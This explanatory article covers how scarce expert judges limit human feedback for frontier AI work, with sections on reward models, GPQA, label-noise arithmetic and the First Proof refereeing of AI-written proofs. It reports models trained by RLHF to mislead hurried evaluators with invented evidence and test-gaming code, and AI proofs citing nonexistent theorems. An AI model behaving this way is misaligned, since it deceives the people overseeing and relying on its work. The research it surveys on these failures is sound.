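# The shortage of qualified experts as a limit on human feedback for frontier AI tasks

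## What is expert feedback, and why do frontier tasks need it?

Expert feedback is specialists' judgement of an AI system's outputs, such as whether a proof holds or whether a change to a program will break something elsewhere. AI developers use it to train and evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A careful general reader can judge the answers to most of what the public asks a chatbot. But developers now also train models for research mathematics, specialised science and large software projects, where people outside the field may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

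The best-known way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, with people comparing short stretches of behaviour. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its use in language models became especially influential because fixed metrics capture the quality of text poorly.

### From a comparison to a training signal

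Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's question. They then collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the first model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

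Suppose a model writes two proofs of a standard lemma from analysis: if a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly to a function *f*, then *f* is continuous. Both proofs compare *f* with the *N*th function in the sequence, for some large *N*, and use that function's continuity to control *f* near a point. Proof A uses one *N* that works for every point, which uniform convergence allows. Proof B chooses *N* after the neighbouring point instead of before it, so *N* can differ from point to point, but the rest of the proof treats *N* as fixed. Proof B may well read more smoothly, but the same argument would also "prove" the lemma for sequences that do not converge uniformly, where the limit can be discontinuous.

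A judge who sees the gap prefers A. The reward model gives each proof a score, *r*, and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. Suppose the reward model initially favours fluent prose and scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2, which gives A a probability of about 0.27. If the judge chose A, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores strongly towards the right order. If the judge missed the gap in the proof and chose B, the loss is only 0.31 and training widens B's lead. The judge's choice is the procedure's only source of information that B is broken, so using this reward model to train the first model will encourage more proofs like B.

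Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human rankings to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine outputs, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. In the last step of training, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the model's score when it drifted far from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for a score produces bad outputs that score well. Ranking nine outputs is a quick way to get 36 comparisons when each output is a paragraph, but ranking nine research proofs takes much more work.

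Two features of preference comparisons matter more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Lambert points out that a chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. A model can still learn from that choice, but a judge who picks the less faulty of two failed proofs has not certified a correct one. Lambert also says comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A new model therefore tends to need new judgements, since those collected for earlier models only partly carry over.

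### What developers use the judgements for

Training can tolerate a lot of random error in human judgements because the reward model averages over a large number of them, but it cannot correct an error that most of the judges share.

Developers also need people to evaluate a finished model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used one team of about 40 contractors both to produce the training comparisons and to carry out the main evaluations. A separate group who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learnt the tastes of the original 40. However, this check would not reveal a mistake that neither group could see, which is the main concern with the two proofs above, though a small one with everyday requests.

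Experts are also needed to check other judges. A developer who wants to rely on a cheaper judge (a generalist, a language model that grades outputs, or a person with an AI assistant) has to find out how often that judge is right, and this requires someone who already knows the answers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, explains that researchers usually pay someone more expert than the participants in an experiment to supply better labels, then measure the participants against those labels. An expert verdict used this way is a reference judgement, which the experiment treats as the truth. Checking a judge may take far fewer expert verdicts than training does, but errors in them make the judge's measured accuracy less reliable.

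### Automatic checks and readers

Many difficult tasks don't need a person to judge each output. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with a stored numerical answer, and a test suite can check a function the model has written. Developers train models directly on such tasks, in a stage that Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treats as separate from RLHF. They can also produce preference data without a person, by pairing a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. Experts still help create the tasks. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, reports that data companies hire them to help build software environments for training models in coding, science and mathematics. But once an expert has written a problem and its check, the check can score any number of attempts.

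A proof in prose has no such check. Its last line is the statement the problem asked for, so a grader has to judge the steps that lead to it. A research claim in biology may wait on an experiment that takes months, and until then someone has to judge whether the reasoning and the controls support it. A design change in a large program can pass every existing test and still make later changes harder, or fail under a load that no test covers. There are also outcomes that nobody should wait for. Leike gives the example of asking whether an AI agent harmed a person during a long series of actions.

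In Lambert's scheme, preference comparisons are largely for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards are for correctness. A prose proof falls between the two. It is right or wrong, like a numerical answer, but only a reader can determine which, and the reader's taste does not matter. Much of the work at the frontier of research is also right or wrong in a way that only a reader can check, so developers need experts for it and cannot simply hire more people.

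The arrangement has stayed workable so far because judging is usually easier than doing. Lambert counts this among the main reasons why preference data works so well. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, compares it to sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play. He claims that it holds for academic research too, but concedes exceptions such as cryptography. The lemma shows how much the advantage can vary. A reader who is shown the step where proof B picks its *N* can confirm the gap in a minute, but finding it unprompted takes a good part of the understanding needed to write proof A.

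### Who counts as a qualified judge

A qualified judge is someone who can tell a correct output from a plausible wrong one, for a specific item and in the time allowed. This definition deliberately leaves out degrees and job titles. A geometry professor who accepts a faulty proof is not a qualified judge of that proof, while a self-taught programmer who has maintained a program for ten years may be the only qualified judge of a change to it. A qualified judge must also accept correct outputs, since anyone can catch every faulty proof by rejecting all proofs.

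Early RLHF projects selected people for qualities other than expertise. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful content. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, and another tenth asked for brainstorming, so subject knowledge would have added little. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. High agreement is reassuring when the question is what people prefer, but it can mislead when the right answer does not depend on the judges, because five readers who all miss the gap in proof B agree perfectly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "evidence model," in which developers treat annotators as sources of evidence about some matter and the sensible way to choose them is by expertise. It cites early work at Anthropic, where researchers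 picked annotators mainly for the sophistication of their dialogues with the model and did not filter them by agreement.

Whether someone is qualified depends on the subfield, because specialists check a step largely by knowing which steps tend to fail, and that knowledge is of limited use in other subfields. It also depends on the time available, since someone who would find a gap in a day may not find it in twenty minutes. As models stop making crude mistakes, fewer people can spot the subtler ones that remain. Leike thought in 2024 that people hired to review chatbot answers could usually still tell whether an answer was good, but he did not expect that to last.

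When nobody has an answer key, a developer can still test whether a judge is qualified by using a method that Leike recommends for testing oversight techniques. The developer plants a flaw in a copy of a real output, shows the judge either the original or the copy, and checks whether the judge finds the flaw. The original can contain other errors, because the test concerns only the planted one. However, people tend to plant errors that are easy to find, and a judge who catches those may still miss the errors that a strong model makes by itself.

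The workforce has changed with the tasks. The InstructGPT contractors of 2022 came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the labelling company Scale AI. Scale AI and its competitors have since turned to specialists in physics, biology, software engineering and finance, as The Decoder reports. In September 2025 the developer xAI reportedly dismissed at least 500 people from its data team while recruiting specialist tutors, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. By August 2026 the training-data supplier Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Low-paid general labelling has not gone away, however, as Perrigo found.

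### A ceiling, or a problem with substitutes

On one view, the shortage of experts will eventually limit what human feedback can do. Model output grows with computing power, so a developer who doubles the hardware can get roughly twice as many proofs in a week. The number of people able to judge those proofs hardly grows, because each of them needed years of training and most already have other work. Leike argues that AI progress lets models take on harder tasks, while the difficulty that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. He expects RLHF to start failing somewhere around the point where the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. He also expects reference judgements to run out, since at some stage there will be no better-qualified people left to hire.

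Having too few experts to judge a task is a different problem from having a task too difficult for anyone to judge. If only ten people in the world can judge a certain proof, the limit is their time, and money or better organisation might help, but more money won't help if nobody can judge it.

The opposing view is that developers can replace most expert judgement, or get much more use from a small amount of it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), researchers gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and measured its preference by the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2". Ordinary readers can judge summaries, so the experiment is weak evidence about replacing experts. The use of AI feedback has since spread widely. Lambert describes AI-generated data as replacing or extending many parts of the RLHF process, and holds that models from GPT-4 onwards give far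 more consistent scores than earlier ones. He adds that nobody outside the leading developers knows the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models. In mathematics, formalisation goes further by removing the need for anyone to judge a proof's steps. Someone translates the proof into a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every line. Anthropic has announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely without human help.

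Where experts cannot be replaced, another option is scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, or supervise it in less time. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed studying these methods on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the time fail. This design still needs specialists to show whether the assisted non-specialists got the right answer. AI graders of prose proofs also depend on expert judgement, because their measured accuracy is only as trustworthy as the reference judgements used to assess them. If a proof is written in Lean, however, a computer can check its steps without a mathematician having to confirm the result.

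## What happens when less qualified or hurried people judge instead?

When a task can't be checked automatically, a developer short of experts can hire less qualified judges or give each judge less time, and hope that collecting more judgments makes up for their lower quality. Whether this works depends on how often the judges are wrong and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Skilled non-experts with a search engine

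GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, measured how far other capable people fall short of experts. Domain experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not settle them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of over 30 minutes per question. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. If everyone guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

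The writers designed the questions to be hard for non-experts, so the 34% score applies to the kind of question for which a developer would want an expert, not to science questions in general. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experts' own score rises only to 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect, so one specialist's verdict on a hard question still has a substantial chance of being wrong.

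Models have since nearly saturated GPQA. The best model scored 39% when the test came out, and frontier models outscored the experts within about a year. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which covers the hardest 198 questions, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. The finding about people still holds because it didn't depend on what models could do. A non-expert could now score above 90% by copying a chatbot's answers, but that person would add nothing to the chatbot's judgment.

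### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Time pressure also makes people worse judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often hurried people approve wrong outputs and whether RLHF makes this worse.

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers to questions about stories. They had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was right, and saw the story and a model's answer with an argument for it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read in that time. For a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story and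 $1.50 for a wrong one, and up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict on a program. The true answers for the stories came from three to five people with no time limit, and those for the programs came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one built from chatbot users' votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators' habit of writing two or three simple tests.

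| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since the student programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed many of the real tests but passed the ones the students thought of.

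Later work has weakened the claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories off early. In 86–88% of the reading examples, the model in training received too little of the story to determine the answer, and the reward model received none of it. The researchers reran one of the two reading experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing correctness. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. In the latter, they found less severe cuts and doubted that these explained most of the effect.

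Wen and colleagues defend their result in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that withholding the story imitates a person who has no time to check a long reference text. This is a stretch as an account of ordinary RLHF, and their paper had not mentioned it. But it fairly describes a developer without qualified judges, whose reward model has to learn from people who could not check the answers either. The effect of such a reward model is less certain than the original experiment suggested. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and training still did not raise reward while lowering correctness. Judges who cannot check answers may therefore produce a misleading model, or just one that learns very little.

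The dispute over the RLHF stage does not affect the earlier figures. Before RLHF, hurried readers already accepted over 40% of the wrong answers, and the programmers accepted about 30% of the wrong programs.

### Confident errors

An output's style also affects which errors people catch. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in model outputs such as news summaries and how-to guides, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A hidden instruction made some outputs sound authoritative and others hesitant. The researchers then checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

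In outputs produced with no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of cases and the researchers in 20.3%. In authoritative outputs, the crowdworkers reported them in 2.2% of cases and the researchers in 24.6%, while in hesitant outputs the rates were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore reported fewer factual errors as the tone became more confident, even though the researchers found more. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 300 examples for each type of error and acknowledge that their own judgments are an imperfect standard. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, since annotators in an earlier part of the study correctly marked down a planted response to a different prompt over 97% of the time.

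Separate groups rated the outputs for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. A reward model trained on such quality ratings may therefore learn to give higher scores to confident outputs. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, which was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Their crowdworkers missed errors that a web search could have exposed, and a search often can't help someone reading a proof outside their own field.

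### What random errors cost

Suppose first that judges make purely random mistakes. Each picks the wrong output with probability *e*, whatever the item and whatever other judges have said. Count a vote for the better output as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. The average vote is then (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*, which is the signal left after the errors cancel part of it. The random scatter around that average shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so when the signal falls to a fifth, a developer needs 25 times as many votes to see it equally well:

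$$\text{labels needed} \propto \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

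where *n* is the number of comparisons and *d* the number of parameters being fitted. Keeping this bound fixed as *e* rises means increasing *n* by the square of the first factor. The proof assumes a simplified model and an error rate that the developer knows and corrects for, so it is a guide to the cost and not an exact price.

An error rate of 0.1 raises the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.6, a rate of 0.3 by about 6, and a rate of 0.4 by 25. At 0.5 the labels are random, and collecting more doesn't help. Sixteen labels from a generalist with an error rate of 0.4 are therefore worth one from a specialist with a rate of 0.1. Hiring generalists is cheaper if they charge less than a sixteenth of the specialist's fee, which is the strongest argument for simply adding raters.

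The factor climbs steeply as the error rate nears one half, and hard tasks push people's error rates in that direction. If the programming students' errors had been random, a developer would have needed about 7 times as many verdicts from them as from a perfect judge at their pre-RLHF error rate of 31.3%, and about 135 times as many at the 45.7% they reached afterwards. For the reading model with the task-specific reward, the error rate rose to 58.5%. Because this is above one half, extra verdicts would make a developer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

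A developer without an answer key might try to estimate *e* from how often two judges agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*² if their errors are independent. On that assumption, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would imply an error rate of about 0.16, which would require just over twice as many labels. But judges who make the same mistake also agree, so the true error rate may be much higher.

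### Why voting leaves shared errors in place

Majority voting is the usual way to get a good verdict from mediocre judges. If each judge errs 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 35% of the time with three judges and about 15% of the time with 25. If each judge errs 60% of the time, a majority of 25 is wrong about 85% of the time. Voting therefore needs independent errors and an error rate below one half on the item being judged. Judges whose average error rate is below one half may still exceed it on some items.

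Suppose four out of five proofs in a batch are easy to judge and the fifth has a subtle gap under fluent prose, like proof B in the earlier example. Each reader errs on 10% of the easy proofs but approves 80% of the subtle false ones, for an average error rate of 24%. Taking a majority vote of 25 readers on each proof cuts that rate only to 20%, whereas it would fall to about 0.2% if the errors were independent and spread evenly across the proofs. Voting removes nearly every mistake on the easy proofs but makes approval of each subtle false one nearly certain. Going from 25 readers to 1,000 would change almost nothing.

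GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, consists of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the right answer never had a non-expert majority. The wrong options were meant to attract people with partial knowledge, and they can attract models too. On a handful of GPQA questions, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option.

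Training then makes a shared error more common. If the judges keep approving proofs like proof B, RLHF trains the model to write more of them. The next batch contains more proofs that the judges cannot judge correctly, so their error rate rises even though the judges have not changed. Random errors don't have this effect, because they don't favour any particular kind of output for the model to learn.

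Research on automatic checkers supports the distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, although they can lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. It concludes that wrong approvals lead to plateaus or collapse if a model can learn to trigger them. It also finds that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections when checkers are equally informative overall. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures how informative a checker is by its distance from random guessing, calculated as the share of correct outputs it approves minus the share of wrong outputs it approves. A judge who approves everything scores zero, even though all the correct proofs pass. If a judge wrongly approves and wrongly rejects at the same rate *e*, the measure is 1 − 2*e*, the same quantity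 as in the label formula.

### What weak labels are still worth

Imperfect labels still carry some information, and models can learn a surprising amount from them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced some of the correct answers in a training set with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, test results mostly stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science. On graph problems they degraded at 50%, as did Llama models.

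*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by contrast, reports that training was already measurably harmed when 20–30% of labels were wrong, and that there was no safe level. When half the labels were wrong, algorithms designed to cope with noise still performed 3.1–7.3% worse than ordinary training on clean data.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the models could already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models cope well with bad rewards on tasks that already suit them, and that even random rewards led to improvement on some of these tasks. Random rewards contain no information about the right answer, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Tolerance measured this way therefore partly reflects existing ability, and a developer cannot count on it for research problems at the edge of what a model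 can do, which are also the ones that need experts. The same study found that letting the model vote on its own answers consistently did worse than using an outside reward, and in the experiments on weak supervision the reward from voting rose sharply while test performance fell.

Weak judges are most useful when their errors are random and the failures they need to catch are obvious. They can reject a program that doesn't run or an answer to the wrong question, and save expert time for the rest. More ambitious uses, such as training a strong model on a weaker judge's labels, are part of scalable oversight.

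A developer can also correct for errors whose rates are known. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the training signal separately for the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, which improves reasoning in models trained with unreliable checkers. To learn these rates for human judges, the developer needs reference judgements from experts that cover subtle errors as well as crude ones, and needs new judgements whenever training changes what the model produces.

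## How many people can judge research-level mathematics?

Mathematics is a good field for counting the people who could supply such reference judgements, because in 2026 AI systems produced so many research-level proofs that mathematicians had to search publicly for people to read them.

### From the profession to a single proof

No register lists the world's research mathematicians. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 of them signed a joint statement in autumn 2026 criticising OpenAI for rushing out a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That figure is a lower limit, and the total is probably several times larger. New mathematicians enter the field slowly, since American universities award only about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, and many of those graduates leave research.

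Very few research mathematicians could referee any given proof. The Mathematics Subject Classification, which journals use to sort papers, divides the field into 63 broad areas and about 6,000 narrow topics. If there were 100,000 active research mathematicians spread evenly across the field, each broad area would have about 1,600 and each narrow topic about 17. This estimate is rough, because mathematicians cluster in popular topics and often work on several. But it suggests that even in a large profession, a proof can have fewer than twenty specialists in its topic, some of whom will have no time to read it.

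Judging a paper often takes more than working in the right broad area. In October 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty AI-written manuscripts connected with his specialism. Only seven seemed relevant to him, Infobae reports.

Journal editors usually ask potential referees one at a time, and outsiders never learn how many refuse. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, needed referees for ten problems at once and published an account of how it found them.

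### First Proof: from open discussion to thirty referees

First Proof tests AI systems on questions that mathematicians encountered and solved in their own research. The solutions are not yet published, so a system cannot look them up. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed the first batch of ten questions, each with a proof of about five pages or less (*First Proof*, 2026). They estimated that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few such questions a year, so the shortage of experts limits how many questions can be written as well as how many answers can be graded. Because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, an expert has to read each answer rather than just compare it with the author's own.

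The organisers did not grade this batch. Anyone could enter, participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much human help the systems received. The only judgement of correctness was whatever consensus emerged in an online discussion, and nobody was assigned to read any solution in full.

OpenAI's entry showed how unreliable a verdict could be under these conditions. The company spent a week producing attempts with its in-house models, working with mathematicians who knew the relevant fields. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then announced that six answers, including the one to problem 2, had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. OpenAI later withdrew its claim about problem 2, leaving five answers it still thought likely to be correct. In their own trials,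 the organisers had found that publicly available models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review.

The second batch, in June 2026, worked much more like a journal. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves, testing OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and combine the results. Academic teams at UCLA and Princeton built two of the harnesses, and a group mostly from ETH Zurich built the third, called ProofCouncil. Each system had one attempt at each of ten problems, a limit of 24 hours, and up to 12 pages for each solution. ProofCouncil lost one answer to server errors, which left 39 solutions to grade.

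The project needed experts even before the systems ran, because a referee had to check each human solution, and some authors revised theirs as a result. To find referees for the grading itself, the organisers asked each problem's authors to name mathematicians qualified to judge it. After several rounds of invitations, they had three referees per problem, 30 in all. Conditions for the search were good, since the authors knew who worked on their topic and the organisers could offer research funding and a place at a meeting at Harvard. Repeated invitations can mean that few people were qualified or that the qualified people were busy, but a developer who needs a verdict has to wait in either case.

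The referees met on 4 and 5 June and did not know which system had written which solution. Editors assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgements, and the editors combined their reports into a single verdict. A solution could be essentially flawless, need minor or major revisions, or deserve rejection. Referees considered an error minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the result.

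In their written decisions, the editors judged five solutions essentially flawless and said another 12 needed only minor revisions, which counted as a pass. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the remaining 19, nearly half of the total. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

### What the referees had to know

Some of the wrong proofs would have got past a capable mathematician from another field. One solution to problem 5, on a heat equation with random noise, cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, which the proof required. The theorem held only *almost* everywhere, with possible exceptions on a set too small to measure. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The problem was also hard for its human authors, who reported needing the right mix of people, since some had the idea for the main argument and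 others knew how to prove the estimates behind it.

In problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few easy steps. The deduction was fine, but all three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem. In problem 3, two solutions relied on lemmas attributed to the literature. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one lemma and pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of the other would settle a form of an open conjecture.

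Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Someone who checks only the steps they can follow will find most of such a proof in order.

The referees mostly agreed on whether a proof worked, and when they disagreed, it was usually about how serious a fault was. On problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless, and the other asked for minor revisions because of unclear wording. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a "fact" that does not appear in the literature, though the referees thought it was probably true. They spent a lot of time considering how to prove it and debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected the solution. On problem 10, a referee estimated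 that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution, and added that only a limited number of experts could understand it as written.

This agreement deserves more trust than agreement among hurried crowdworkers, because the referees gave reasons that others can check, such as a counterexample or a missing theorem. It offers less protection against a flawed proof that looks right to everyone qualified to read it. Some topics may also have hardly anyone else who could serve as an independent check. On problem 2, for example, an anonymous referee complained that a solution cited several older papers but not "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, so he was evidently the referee.

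### Cheaper proofs, the same number of readers

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 in total, or about $12 each. The harnesses cost far more. The UCLA system cost $4,799, ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for the nine problems it answered, and the Princeton system used about $1,014 of computing at list prices. Each solution, whatever it cost, then needed at least two specialists to judge it.

Anthropic and OpenAI paid for part of the judging through unrestricted donations. First Proof put the money towards creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee, but did not use it to pay its editors or directors. Foundations gave further support, partly so that First Proof could test academic systems as well as commercial ones. Because OpenAI was both a donor and an entrant, it was especially important that the referees did not know who had written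 each solution.

The third batch followed in October. Thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the work of five systems. First Proof (2026) announced that this time each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil got nine right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 10 | 10 |
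| Systems | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Referees | None appointed | 30 | 30 |
| Problems with at least one passing solution | No formal grading | 7 | 10 |
| Cost of OpenAI's ten answers | Not recorded | $117 | $36 |

The cost of OpenAI's answers fell by more than two thirds in four months, and the answers improved. But the organisers still needed thirty people to meet in person for two days.

According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers now gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, and a mark could be negative. The stated aim was to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that marks ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as correct, and that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the problems. Each refusal left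 two or three experts with one fewer doubtful proof to check. Reviewers still found major errors in everything submitted by Humanize, a harness that was built on the openly downloadable model Kimi K3 and cost about $2,000 to run.

Better mathematics did not always make the reviewers' work easier. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. If a solution doesn't make clear where a borrowed step comes from, the reader has to know the source already or work out the step again.

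Solutions to famous problems have less trouble finding readers, because anyone in the field would want to know whether they are right. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit-distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the result, three times as many as First Proof assigned to its most intricate solutions. A lemma that matters to one forthcoming paper can't attract nine volunteers, and most of what a model produces in training will be closer to such a lemma than to a famous problem.

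### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, two days before the First Proof reviewers met, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an internal evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s.

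In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42%. But they add that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Calling a problem "solved" can mean that a proof has been claimed, verified or understood. A developer claims a result by publishing a proof. To verify it, someone has to establish that the steps are sound and that they prove the intended statement. Mathematicians understand it when they can explain why the argument works and use its ideas elsewhere, which may come much later or never. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives an example of a claimed result that no person has checked. Its AI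 system holds a proof that every tree with at most seven leaves is "graceful", meaning that one can number its vertices so that the differences along the edges are exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof depends on 1,587 recorded facts, and an AI reviewer has accepted it.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, hypotheses and a citation. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.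 A company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had published about half of the results without fully verifying them.

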